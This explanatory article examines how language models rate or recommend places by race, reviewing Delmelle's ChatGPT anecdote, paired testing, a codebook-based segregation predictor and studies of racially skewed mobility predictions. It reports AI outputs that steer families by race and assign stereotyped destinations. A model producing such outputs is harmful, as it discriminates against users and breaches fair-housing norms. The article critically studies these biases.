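# Stereotype risks when language models estimate which racial or ethnic groups a place appeals to

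## How a language model is asked whom a place suits

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where to rent, which restaurant to try and whether a district is safe after dark. Some questions about places are openly about race, as when a researcher asks a model how strongly a café attracts Black, white, Asian or Hispanic customers. Others involve race indirectly, through a detail about the person asking or just the name of a neighbourhood. An appeal estimate is a model's rating or prediction of how strongly a place attracts or repels members of a racial or ethnic group. It may reflect real patterns in where people live and go, stereotypes about the group, or a mixture that is hard to separate. Nearly all the research concerns cities in the United States.

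Elizabeth Delmelle, who teaches city planning at the University of Pennsylvania, described a small demonstration of the problem at a panel there in April 2026. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Can AI help homebuyers find the right neighborhood?*, Delmelle had used her husband's ChatGPT account to ask whether Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, was a good place to raise small children. The answer was no for most of Kensington. When she asked about West Philadelphia, the answer was that it depended, and it ruled out anywhere south of 65th Street in the Kingsessing area or beyond 51st Street. Delmelle called this racial steering, the practice of directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race, which US housing law forbids. She then told ChatGPT that she was really helping a friend's family, who were Black, and asked whether this changed the advice. The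 new answer described Kingsessing as possibly a wonderful place to live, with a long history as a majority-Black neighbourhood, and Kensington as a fine option too.

The chat illustrates the worry but proves very little. Delmelle reported a single conversation, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Her follow-up changed two things at once, since the home was now for a friend's family instead of her own. Asking "does that change your advice?" also tends to encourage a yes. The account includes no matching chat about a white friend.

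A paired test deals with these problems. The tester sends two requests that differ only in the person's race, each in a fresh conversation, and repeats them often enough to distinguish a real difference from chance variation. Any consistent difference in the answers then comes from race. The method predates chatbots. US fair-housing investigators send home-seekers of different races but similar finances and housing needs to the same estate agent, and compare what the agent shows them. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, applied the method to language models by sending each request 20 times for a Black buyer, a Hispanic buyer, a white buyer and a buyer of unstated race.

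### Four forms of the question

Delmelle began her chat by asking about named neighbourhoods without mentioning any racial or ethnic group, and ended by asking where a Black family should live. These are two of the four forms the question takes in research and everyday use. The example of each form uses an imaginary street, Tamsin Street.

**Rating a place from a group's viewpoint.** Urban researchers ask language models to rate places using persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as if it were a member of a given group. Such a prompt might read, "Imagine you are Hispanic. From 0 to 10, how much does the diner on Tamsin Street appeal to you?" *Invisible Walls in Cities* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has a model take the part of five racial and ethnic groups in turn and rate places of interest, meaning single venues such as restaurants, shops and parks. The aim is to predict experienced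 segregation, which is how far the racial make-up of a place's visitors differs from that of the city's residents. It is distinct from residential segregation. In a city that is half Black and half white, a diner whose customers are also half Black and half white shows no experienced segregation, even if everyone on the surrounding blocks is white.

**Predicting where a member of a group goes.** Questions like "Andre is a Black man. Which did he visit today, the thrift store or the art gallery on Tamsin Street?" also come mostly from researchers. Travel researchers have begun to use language models to forecast trips and write invented travel diaries. If a planner fills a simulated city with such residents, the model's guesses about them become part of the simulation. Wu and Wang (2024), in *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, gave three models a first name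 and four kinds of venue to choose from, then asked again with the person's race and gender added.

**Recommending places to someone of stated or implied race.** A user might write, "I'm Black and moving here with two kids. Should we rent on Tamsin Street?" Ordinary users often ask for recommendations, usually without mentioning race. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) follows JoAnne Kim, who asked for somewhere quiet, walkable and dog-friendly with good transit. ChatGPT suggested three places, and she and her husband moved to one of them. In a Bank of America survey (2026), 52% of prospective US buyers who had used AI had researched neighbourhoods, market trends or property values with it. Only one prospective buyer in five had used AI for home-buying research in the past year, according to MBA Newslink's *Bank of America*,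 so at most about one in ten had asked about neighbourhoods. That share may well grow, as the listing sites RentCafe and Apartments.com both launched chatbots in 2026 and Zillow's listings are available inside ChatGPT.

Some people do bring up race. The property-trade news site Inman (2023) reported that Florida broker Sean Frank got ChatGPT to identify predominantly Jewish and Black neighbourhoods and then link to homes for sale in them. Zillow now says its ChatGPT app shouldn't answer a request for "predominantly Hispanic areas".

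More often, a request contains only a hint of the user's race. Researchers call anything in a request that signals the user's group an identity cue, which can be explicit or implicit. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds in requests for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some of its imaginary users wrote "keep in mind, I am Black", while others only mentioned an organisation linked to a group or wrote in a dialect linked to one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), which covers medical, salary and legal advice, adds two more implicit cues, a first name such as Tyrone and the record of an earlier conversation. Implicit cues can mislead, since many people volunteer for organisations that mainly serve a group other than their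 own. Users who state their race may also want the model to take it into account, but those who only let slip a hint haven't asked for that.

**Judging a named neighbourhood, with no group mentioned.** A user might ask a model, "How safe is it to walk alone at night on Tamsin Street? Answer from 1 to 10." Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, put almost exactly this question to seven models about 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. Delmelle asks a looser version in her research. Harvard's *Digital Gossip and Neighborhood Value* (2026), a notice for one of her talks, describes a project that prompts Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for the reputations Chicago neighbourhoods have on sites like Reddit. Travellers and renters have reason to ask a model too, because human agents tend to be guarded about bad neighbourhoods. Delmelle thinks fair-housing law makes agents guarded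 and sends buyers online for "the unfiltered truth". Her point about the law is in dispute. In a letter from the US housing department, *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, Trainor tells agents that merely discussing crime or schools breaks no law.

A question about a neighbourhood's safety can bring out a racial stereotype even if it doesn't mention race. If a model's training text describes Black neighbourhoods as dangerous more often than their crime figures warrant, the name of such a neighbourhood can be enough for the model to describe it as dangerous too.

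### Where the answer comes from

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, so what it produces about a street is shaped by the words that often appear near its name. If Tamsin Street were real, that text would include restaurant reviews, property listings, local news, forum threads and census tables. These sources differ greatly in how well they represent a street. A census table counts everybody, but a listing is written to sell a flat, and newspapers report crimes but not uneventful evenings. Some streets also get far more text than others. Nguyen and Lin counted how often each neighbourhood's name occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text, as a rough gauge of how much text about it a model is likely to have been trained on.

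A language model's answer can leave out disagreement about a place. Before Delmelle showed her audience ChatGPT's answer about Kensington, she read out replies from a Reddit thread on the same neighbourhood. One person thought a newcomer would be fine, another that it varied block by block, and a third that Kensington was big enough to hold both a "drug nightmare" and a $100 French dinner. Readers of the thread have to weigh these opinions themselves, while ChatGPT's answer gave a single verdict in bold type.

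The other source is the prompt. Fan and colleagues include customers' reviews and photographs of each venue, a listing site can supply its own data, and a chatbot with web search fetches pages and adds them to the conversation by itself. Even a single comment may influence the answer. Charlie Marshall, who lets flats in the Philadelphia suburb of Ardmore, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one Reddit user's praise for a building was "apparently gold for ChatGPT". It is not known whether the comment reached ChatGPT in training or through a live search.

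A reader can check a rating against reviews supplied in the prompt, but can't easily trace one that comes from the model's training. Supplying reviews also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If it gives a diner 8 out of 10 for Hispanic customers, the reason may be something the reviewers wrote or just the diner's Spanish name. Samad and colleagues instead switched off internet access so that their tests would show what the models produce unaided.

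### Stereotypes and base rates

A stereotype is a general belief about a group that someone applies to a member without checking whether it fits that person. The belief may be based on something true about the group, or it may be false of the group too. Finding out requires the base rate, which is how common the trait actually is in the group.

Suppose that, of the people who visit either the thrift store or the gallery on Tamsin Street, 55% of the Black visitors and 45% of the white visitors pick the thrift store. These base rates differ by 10 points. A model that predicts 80% and 20% correctly predicts which group is more likely to pick the thrift store, but it exaggerates the gap to 60 points. Predicting a larger difference between groups than the real one is called amplification.

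The form of the question alone can cause amplification. If a model is asked where Andre went, can give only one answer, and always names the likelier place, it will assign every Black visitor to the thrift store and every white visitor to the gallery. The gap between the groups in its answers is then 100 points, even though each answer is the best available guess. Such guesses are right only 55 times in 100, barely better than chance.

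Checking for amplification requires a measured base rate, and often there isn't one. Wu and Wang found usable figures for trips to work in a national travel survey, but had none to compare with their models' predictions about galleries and soup kitchens. Safety ratings are somewhat easier to check because cities publish crime records. Calibration is how closely ratings follow a measured quantity such as recorded crime.

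### The ecological fallacy

A correct figure for an area can mislead when the question is about a person. Inferring a person's traits from the average of their area is called the ecological fallacy. Studies of experienced segregation risk this mistake because the visit records that Fan and colleagues use include each visitor's home census area but not their race. The racial mix of a diner's customers is therefore an estimate based on the mix of the areas where they live.

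Suppose the area around Tamsin Street has 1,000 residents, 800 Black and 200 white, and 100 of them eat at the diner. An estimate based on the area's average would count 80 of those customers as Black and 20 as white. But if 60 are actually white, then 30% of the white residents eat there (60 of 200) and only 5% of the Black residents do (40 of 800). The diner appeals far more to white residents, the opposite of what the estimate suggests. If the city as a whole is half Black and half white, the estimate puts the diner's customers at 30 points more Black than the city when they are really 10 points whiter. This risk disappears only where everyone in an area belongs to one group. The smallest areas with published demographics typically have 600 to 3,000 residents, which is enough people for an area to include more than one group.

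Advice can go wrong in the same way. If four in five residents of a street are Black, a chatbot still can't tell whether a particular Black family wants to live there, since the family may care mostly about the commute. The proportion also doesn't show what the residents themselves preferred, because prices and a long history of housing discrimination have strongly influenced who lives where in American cities. ChatGPT's changed answer about Kingsessing follows the same faulty reasoning, that a majority-Black neighbourhood must suit a Black family.

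### Where opinions divide

There are four views on asking language models which racial or ethnic groups a place suits. Researchers such as Fan and colleagues see it as a way to measure a kind of segregation that housing statistics miss. Critics such as Wu and Wang respond that the models repeat and exaggerate stereotypes. A third view is that users who mention being Black or Hispanic may want that to count, and an answer that ignores it serves them less well. The fourth, from fair-housing law, is that sorting people into places by race is discrimination even when every fact behind it is accurate. These views divide over three questions. The first is whether a model's factual knowledge of a place can be separated from stereotype. The case for measurement depends heavily on this being possible, while the discrimination argument holds either way. The second is whether race still affects a newer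 model's answers when it chooses from a fixed list of places instead of recommending places from memory. If it doesn't, much of the worry applies to older models and older ways of using them. The third is which remedies work, since blocking every mention of race would also fail users who want theirs to count.

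## The case for using appeal ratings to study segregation

City planners have good data on where people of different races live, but much poorer data on where they eat, shop and spend their afternoons. Researchers who build appeal-rating tools argue that a city has to find barriers before it can lower them. If residents of one race avoid a park, the city must first notice, and then work out whether the reason is the bus route, the prices or the way other visitors treat them.

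The best support for this argument comes from research on income, not race. Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues (2022), in *Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities*, used phone-location records of 9.6 million people in the United States to count 1.6 billion times two of them crossed paths. In the typical metropolitan area, these encounters were 38% less segregated by income than people's homes. But encounters in the ten largest metropolitan areas were 67% more segregated than in areas with fewer than 100,000 people, although scholars had long expected big, crowded cities to mix people. The reason seems to be that larger areas give people more choice of where to go. The average resident of a very large area has 22 times as many restaurants within 10 kilometres as the average resident of a small one, and those restaurants differ more in how well off their customers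 are.

Planners can partly influence how much richer and poorer people mix. They mixed more where shopping centres and plazas stood between their neighbourhoods. The ten areas with hubs best placed to bridge such neighbourhoods were 53% less segregated than the ten with the worst-placed hubs. This is a correlation, but it held when Nilforoshan and colleagues controlled for population size, race and inequality. Planners could not have found it from housing statistics alone.

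Visit records can show that a group stays away from a place, but not the reason, which reviews sometimes give. A customer may write that the waiter switched to Spanish for her grandmother, or that the last bus leaves too early for her to finish dinner. *How Segregated Is Urban Consumption?* (Davis, Dingel and colleagues, 2020) had already used Yelp reviews to study racial segregation in New York restaurants without a language model. It treated reviews mainly as evidence that their writers had been to the restaurants. It found that travel time strongly affects where people eat, so segregated dining partly follows from segregated housing, and that social frictions also affect people's choices.

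Fan and colleagues, who presented their system at the Web Conference in 2026, wanted to use the content of the reviews. There are far too many reviews for a research team to read, and they are often vague or contradict one another. A language model can process them quickly, but it can't make up for missing ones. People who avoid a restaurant because they expect to feel unwelcome rarely review it.

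### From reviews to 45 ratings

The system starts by having a language model draft a codebook, a list of themes with definitions that lets different readers sort the same material consistently. Social researchers normally write the codebook themselves after reading a sample of interviews.

The model first reads a venue's name, reviews and images and proposes explanations for who goes there. The system then shows it the gap between the venue's visitors and the people who live nearby, and the model keeps the explanations that fit. Suppose Black people make up a smaller share of visitors to the imaginary diner on Tamsin Street than of residents on the surrounding blocks. The model might have proposed that the diner is a local institution serving mostly its neighbours, or that a write-up in a food magazine brings in customers from across the city. Only the magazine explanation fits the gap, so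 the model keeps it.

The explanations that remain after many venues form a codebook with nine parts, including "cultural resonance and appeal", "accessibility and convenience", and "community engagement and local involvement". The model uses the codebook to summarize each venue's reviews and to answer persona prompts for the five racial and ethnic groups. For each group, it scores the venue from 0 to 10 on each of the nine parts, which gives 45 scores per venue.

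A separate predictor estimates the venue's segregation from the 45 ratings, figures on the local population, and text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It learns which combinations of these inputs go with high or low segregation from venues whose segregation is already known.

Splitting appeal into nine parts is the most attractive feature of the design. An ordinary statistical predictor might flag a library as segregated without indicating why. If the library scores 8 for Hispanic residents on cultural appeal but 2 on accessibility, the planner can look for an access problem, such as a missing bus stop. This helps only if the accessibility rating is right, because a wrong one could lead the planner to spend money on a bus stop when the problem is that nobody at the desk speaks Spanish.

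A persona prompt also produces a single score for everyone in a group. The same Hispanic rating covers a student who grew up two streets away and a grandmother who arrived last year. Other researchers have found that persona prompts tend to understate differences within groups in this way.

### What the segregation score leaves out

Fan and colleagues measure a venue's experienced segregation with this formula:

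S = k × Σ |visitor share − city share|

Σ means a sum over the racial and ethnic groups. Each term is the difference between a group's share of the venue's visitors and its share of the city's residents, with any minus sign dropped. The sum is multiplied by k, a constant that sets the scale. A venue whose visitors have the same racial and ethnic mix as the city scores zero.

Dropping the minus signs makes sense for measuring segregation, because a venue that attracts too few members of a group is as unrepresentative as one that attracts too many. But it also removes the information about which groups are overrepresented and which are underrepresented. Suppose a city is half Black and half white, and on Tamsin Street the thrift store's visitors are 80% Black and 20% white, while the gallery's are 20% Black and 80% white.

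- Thrift store: |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6, so S = 0.6k
- Gallery: |0.2 − 0.5| + |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.6, so S = 0.6k

The two venues have opposite appeal but the same segregation score, S. A model could get the appeal of both backwards, rating the thrift store 9 for white visitors and 2 for Black visitors, and the gallery the reverse. A predictor built on these ratings could still get both scores exactly right, since it only has to learn that a wide gap between the ratings goes with a high S. So accuracy on S doesn't show that the rating for any one group is right.

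More errors are possible with five groups. In a city divided equally among them, a venue might draw 30% of its visitors from one group, 10% from another and 20% from each of the other three. It would score 0.2k. There are 20 ways to choose which group is over-represented and which is under-represented, and all 20 give the same score.

S also mixes a venue's appeal with its location. A pharmacy may appeal equally to everybody, but if it is in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black and serves mostly people who live there, about 80% of its customers will be Black. In the half-Black city it scores 0.6k, the same as the thrift store. White residents use it less because they have a nearer pharmacy, not because they are avoiding this one. Davis and colleagues found this effect of travel time in New York.

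The feedback that shapes the codebook handles location better, because it compares visitors with nearby residents instead of the whole city. But the two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the diner's neighbourhood is 80% Black, its visitors are 65% Black and the city is 50% Black. The diner's share of Black visitors is then 15 points below the neighbourhood's share of Black residents and 15 points above the city's. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the model learns about appeal from the comparison with the neighbourhood, while the predictor's accuracy depends on the comparison with the city.

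### How well the predictions did

Fan and colleagues tested the system in four cities and compared it with simpler versions and with direct prompting, which means asking a language model for the segregation score outright.

| What produced the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Local population figures alone | 0.316 |
| The 45 appeal ratings alone | 0.038 |
| The system without the codebook | 0.350 |
| The full system | 0.389 |
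| Direct prompting | −4.4 to −10.7 |

R² is the share of the variation between venues that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average for every venue. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

Direct prompting did far worse. An R² of −4.4 means squared errors 5.4 times as large as those from guessing the average, and −10.7 means 11.7 times as large. If someone pastes some reviews into a chatbot and asks it to score a restaurant's segregation, the score is unlikely to be accurate. The result is weaker evidence that the models can't distinguish more segregated venues from less segregated ones, because using the wrong scale can greatly lower R². If real scores typically lie 0.1 from their average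 and a model scores every venue exactly 0.3 too high, it ranks all the venues perfectly and still gets an R² of −8.

The full system did best, but most of its accuracy comes from the population figures, which reach an R² of 0.316 by themselves. Adding everything the language model contributes raises that to 0.389. In their abstract, Fan and colleagues report the improvement as a 22.79% rise in R² and a 9.33% fall in average squared error. The first figure sounds large because it is a percentage of a small number. The typical error, taken as the square root of the average squared error, falls from about 83% to about 78% of what a planner would get by guessing the average for every venue.

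That is a real improvement and might be useful to a city comparing hundreds of venues, but it is a weak basis for judging any one restaurant.

The codebook seems to account for about half the gain, since R² drops from 0.389 to 0.350 without it. But the codebook guides both the summaries and the ratings, and the paper doesn't test a version that removes only the ratings. The extra accuracy could come mainly from better-organised summaries, with the 45 ratings adding little. This is plausible because the ratings alone explain less than 4% of the variation (R² = 0.038).

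The low figure of 0.038 could mean that the ratings are wrong, but it could also mean that the predictor couldn't use good ratings. S is high when a venue leans strongly towards either group and low in the middle, so its graph is V-shaped. In the half-Black city, venues whose visitors are 20%, 50% and 80% Black score 0.6k, 0 and 0.6k. A predictor that only adds up weighted ratings can't reproduce that shape, even if every rating is correct. The ratings also leave out who lives nearby, which strongly affects who visits. An error figure for each group would distinguish between the two explanations.

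Fan and colleagues report that the codebook improved predictions across three different cities, which suggests that it doesn't only describe the quirks of one. They also got nearly identical results with four different base models, the language models that read and rate, so a planner doesn't need one particular company's product. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the ratings are true, however, because the models learned from similar kinds of text and may have picked up the same stereotypes. The population figures, which supply most of the accuracy, were also the same whichever model was used.

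Fan and colleagues first posted the study in February 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since. A newer model might well read reviews better, but the score still wouldn't distinguish the thrift store from the gallery.

### Visitors whose race nobody recorded

The formula needs each group's share of a venue's visitors. Fan and colleagues estimate those shares from the make-up of the visitors' home block groups (small census areas), which risks the ecological fallacy described earlier.

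The same shortcut affects the feedback that the model uses to write the codebook. Suppose everyone who eats at the diner lives in the block group around it. The imputed mix of visitors is then identical to the mix of neighbours, whichever residents actually eat there, so the gap would be zero even if every Black resident avoided the diner. The feedback can detect a barrier only when the barrier changes which areas visitors come from.

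Neighbours sort themselves in ways that such data miss. Nilforoshan and colleagues found that encounters inside people's home areas were 41% more segregated by income than if neighbours mixed at random, and they cite earlier research that found something similar for race. Only 2.4% of the encounters they counted took place within the home area, so this problem is probably worse for a corner shop than for a restaurant downtown. But sorting can continue after people leave the neighbourhood. If a Black resident and a white resident of the same block both go downtown and choose different restaurants, the imputation assigns them both the same mixture of races.

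The problem can be partly avoided for income. Nilforoshan and colleagues estimated each person's economic status from the rent value of their home, which they describe as more accurate than using a neighbourhood average. A home's rent gives some indication of the household's money, but no comparable detail about a building reveals the race of the person inside.

In *Estimating Diversity at Points of Interest (POIs) in Atlanta, Georgia*, Lee used the same kind of records for 4,952 places in 2019 but was more careful about what they show. Lee describes visitors by the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they come from, warns about the ecological fallacy, and notes that the data may miss most travellers and count some workers as visitors.

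The last of these warnings matters a good deal for appeal ratings, because if a steakhouse's kitchen staff commute from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, their shifts can look like Hispanic customers' enthusiasm for steak. A model shown that gap might well attribute it to something in the reviews. Visits by actual customers can also mislead. Lee found that residents of majority-Black or lower-income neighbourhoods often went to places in neighbourhoods unlike their own, more so than residents of majority-white or higher-income neighbourhoods. Some of those trips may reflect a shortage of shops nearer home rather than taste.

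### Whether guided prompting reduces bias

Fan and colleagues claim that guiding the model through the codebook mitigates its bias, which is plausible. If a researcher only asks how much a diner appeals to Hispanic customers, the model can go straight from the diner's Spanish name to a high number. The codebook makes it consider accessibility, community involvement and the other parts separately, with the reviews available. The explanations behind the codebook have also been tested against some data, unlike an ordinary chatbot answer.

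But an explanation can fit the data and still be a stereotype. If taquerias drew more visitors from mostly Hispanic areas than expected from the surrounding blocks, the reason could be that Hispanic people like Mexican food. It could also be that these taquerias are cheap, have Spanish-speaking staff, or stay open after the late shift ends. The gap between visitors and neighbours can't distinguish among these explanations, and a model will probably produce the one about food most easily because its training text contains so many versions of it. Once that explanation is in the codebook, the model may apply it to a Cuban family with no special interest in Mexican food.

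A sample summary in the paper links a venue's cuisine and transport connections to particular groups. Both links could be sound, since groups differ on average in what they cook at home and in how many of them own cars. A planner would also want to know if people who depend on buses can't reach a venue. But if the model assumed that Black customers come by bus when no reviewer mentioned it, the summary presents a stereotype as a finding.

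The paper reports no error figure for any single group and no test for stereotypes, so only the argument supports the claim about bias. Fan and colleagues already had most of what a first test would need, because their formula computes a signed difference for every group at every venue before dropping the minus signs. For the thrift store, the differences are +30 points for Black visitors and −30 for white visitors. Comparing these differences with the ratings would show whether the model tends to give the higher number to the right group. Repeating the comparison with and without the codebook would show whether guided prompting helps.

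Errors in the imputed race figures would affect such a check. Researchers could reduce these errors by focusing on venues whose visitors come mainly from areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group, but this would leave out the mixed neighbourhoods that may interest them most.

In a second test, which needs no visit data, researchers replace the diner's Spanish name with an English one, keep its reviews and photographs the same, and ask the model for new ratings. If the average Hispanic rating over many repeats falls from 8 to 5, the name accounted for three points. Customers respond to names too, so some change could be justified, but a large one would suggest that the model relied more on the name than on the reviews.

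Better prompts may not be enough. Lin Chen, joint first author of the codebook study, later worked with Weng and Moro to audit restaurant recommendations from five models. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports that some differences by users' income and age persisted even when every user stated the same budget. The audit didn't vary race.

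The ethics statement in the codebook study addresses data privacy, a reasonable concern when a project uses people's movements and reviews. But keeping reviewers anonymous doesn't prevent false generalisations about a group. A rating of 2 out of 10 for Black visitors could discourage a business from trying to attract them, even if it identifies no individual.

### What readers gained from the summaries

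Fan and colleagues also found, in a study with 75 participants, that summaries written with the codebook helped readers perceive how socially inclusive a venue was. This matters to their case because a tool for planners has to be useful to people as well as to a predictive model, and few planners have time to read 400 reviews of one venue.

The study covered only four venues, so the result may depend heavily on which four were chosen. The participants were researchers recruited by snowball sampling, in which early recruits bring in people they know, who tend to be similar to them. Researchers also have more practice than most people at getting information out of a summary. Shop owners, council staff or local residents might read the same text differently. Inclusiveness is also a judgement about the venue as a whole, so a reader could correctly conclude that a bar isn't very inclusive but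 be wrong about who feels excluded.

### Measuring barriers without rating groups

Anyone with complete visit data for a venue can calculate S directly, so predicting it is useful where such data are missing. Appeal ratings are useful if they help explain the result. In *Beyond Distance*, Weng, Kim and colleagues (2025) detected hidden barriers from movement data in 11 US cities, without having a model answer on behalf of any racial group. Their method can detect barriers rooted in segregation as well as visible ones such as highways and rivers.

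*VISAGE*, from tsinghua-fib-lab, the same research group as the codebook study, uses satellite and street-level images to estimate how much people of different incomes mix in a community. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.770 with the measured values across 10,030 communities in 31 US cities. This result can't be compared directly with those for restaurants and shops, because it concerns income and whole communities. But it shows that a model can help researchers study segregation through physical features, such as high fences and public spaces, without relying on assumptions about what a typical Black or Hispanic person would like.

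These methods avoid one source of stereotypes, but they give up something Fan and colleagues were trying to provide. A map of movements can show that few people cross an avenue, and a photograph can show a fence, but neither contains a customer's account of being ignored at the counter. A planner who wants such accounts could ask residents about relevant reviews that a model has found and quoted, without having the model score the venue on a group's behalf.

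## The case that the models repeat and exaggerate stereotypes

Critics of appeal estimates doubt that they reflect how a group feels about a place. They think a planner who asks how well a diner suits Black customers will mostly get back what other people have written about them. The starkest numbers supporting this view come from Wu and Wang, who asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet where people with 2,675 common first names had been. All three models date from 2024, so this early result may not hold for current chatbots.

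### A name, a race and four places

In the questions about money, the model had to pick one of four venues, two from a wealth-related list (resort, art gallery, fine-dining restaurant, designer home store) and two from a poverty-related list (soup kitchen, public assistance office, thrift store, public transport hub). Wu and Wang paired every name with each of eight combinations of race and gender, so "John" was a white man in one prompt and an Asian woman in another.

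With a name alone, GPT-4o picked a wealth-related place 96.8% of the time. Once the prompt stated race and gender, the shares were:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Asian | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Hispanic | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| Black | 32.9% | 49.1% |

Every group had the same names, so the stated race and gender must account for the differences.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to divide two wealth-related and two poverty-related places between two people. When the prompt gave only their names, 48.0% of the places it assigned to Black men in comparisons with white people were wealth-related, close to an even split. When the prompt also stated race, the share fell to 0.5%. It fell from 51.0% to 0.5% for Hispanic women and from 48.0% to 28.2% for Asian men.

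The names may partly explain the near-even split. The ten white men include Stanislaw, Krzysztof and Piotr, the list of Black men includes the name Gwendolyn, and the list of Hispanic women includes Raymundo. A model might well treat a Polish name differently from a name like Scott, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o ignores race when a name only hints at it. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of signalling identity across seven models and found that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions about bias. The choice of names doesn't account for the 0.5% result, though, because that prompt stated each person's race explicitly.

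The results for Gemini and Claude are harder to interpret because both models often refused to answer. Gemini refused 87.5% of the questions about wealth and poverty that mentioned a Black person, and Claude refused 37.5%. Wu and Wang estimate that Gemini gave a Black person less than 1/400 of a white person's odds of going somewhere wealth-related, but they left out the refusals, so the estimate describes only the minority of questions Gemini answered. GPT-4o refused fewer than 1 question in 200, so its figures are the most reliable.

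### Whether "amplify" is the right word

Wu and Wang say in their title that the models amplify disparities. The results show that GPT-4o treats Black and white men very differently, but without a base rate for the wealth-related and poverty-related places, they don't show how much of the difference is exaggeration.

Wu and Wang compared GPT-4o's predictions about "career-related" places with trips to work in the national travel survey. In the survey, work accounts for 12.8% of white men's trips and 9.4% of white women's, a ratio of about 1.4. GPT-4o chose a career-related place for 12.2% of white men and about 2% of white women, a ratio of about six. Work accounts for between 11.9% and 13.6% of men's trips in each racial group in the survey, but GPT-4o chose a career-related place for 33.5% of Black men.

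This is weaker evidence of amplification than it seems, because the career-related places are an employment centre, a career consultation centre, a professional training centre and an industry conference centre, and few people commute to any of these. Many people go to an employment centre because they have no job, so GPT-4o's high figure for Black men could reflect a stereotype about unemployment, which a survey of work trips can't confirm or rule out.

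The forced choice also inflates the gaps. A model that always names the likelier place turns a 55% tendency into 100%. Making the model divide places between two people inflates the gaps further. Suppose that 55% of white visitors to Tamsin Street choose the gallery over the thrift store, and 45% of Black visitors do. A model is told that Tom, who is white, and Andre, who is Black, visited the street, and that one went to the gallery and the other to the thrift store. It has to say who went where.

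- Tom at the gallery, Andre at the thrift store: 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025
- Andre at the gallery, Tom at the thrift store: 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025

Tom is therefore the gallery visitor in about 60% of such cases (0.3025 out of 0.505). A model that always gives its best guess will pick him every time, and would do the same if the real figures were 51% and 49%. So the 0.5% for Black men could come from a very small difference in the model's estimates. GPT-4o's answers suggest that the format matters a great deal, since it gave Black men a wealth-related place 32.9% of the time when it considered them one at a time.

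The forced choice is a weaker excuse for that 32.9%. When the question is about one person, the best guess differs between groups only if their real tendencies fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 10% of Black visitors and 5% of white visitors chose a soup kitchen over a gallery, the gallery would be the best guess for both groups. GPT-4o's answers would be good guesses only if most Black men, but almost no white men, were more likely to visit the poverty-related places, which is hard to believe. People of every race probably visit transport hubs and thrift stores more often than resorts and designer shops. If so, the 95.2% for white men is the bigger mistake.

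The format also doesn't excuse the results when someone uses the answers. If a planner used them to simulate a city, hardly any of the Black residents would visit the gallery, even if each guess was reasonable by itself. Asking the model for percentages would at least let it answer 55% and 45%.

### A check against phone records

*Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with real behaviour, using 2021 location records from 976,652 phones in the Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco areas. The models used census and street data on each small area to predict whether its residents' mobility was low, middling or high on eight measures, such as total distance travelled. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was the most accurate language model on most measures, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

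Abrar and colleagues also asked Gemma whether each fact about an area raised or lowered the prediction, for seven measures in four cities (28 combinations). Gemma associated a larger Black population with lower mobility in all 25 combinations where its answers showed a clear pattern. It associated a larger Asian population with higher mobility in all 25 clear cases, although in the phone records a larger Asian population was associated with lower mobility in 27 of the 28 combinations. Gemma was mostly wrong about Hispanic population in the same way.

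Gemma often got the direction of the difference backwards, so "exaggeration" is the wrong word. It seems to have applied one fixed idea about each group to every city and almost every kind of travel, which fits the critics' picture of a stereotype quite well. But Gemma gave these explanations in response to a separate prompt, so they may not match what drove its predictions. The data also describe areas, so reading them as facts about Asian residents would risk the ecological fallacy.

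### Answering as a member of a group

Fan and colleagues' 0-to-10 ratings depend on persona prompts, which raises the question of whether a model can represent a group's views at all. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give two reasons for doubt in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. People rarely state their race when they write online, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

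They tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as members of each group, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of actual members or to those of people imagining them.

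When models speaking as a white person described what it is like to be white in America today, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to white people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24. GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, explained its views on immigration by saying it couldn't see crowds at the border. Black and Asian personas didn't show the same consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention being white, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. They found no such effect for any racial group when models judged whether a message was toxic. Rating a diner from 0 to 10 is arguably more like judging a message than describing one's life, so the criticism that models give outsiders' views is weaker for appeal ratings.

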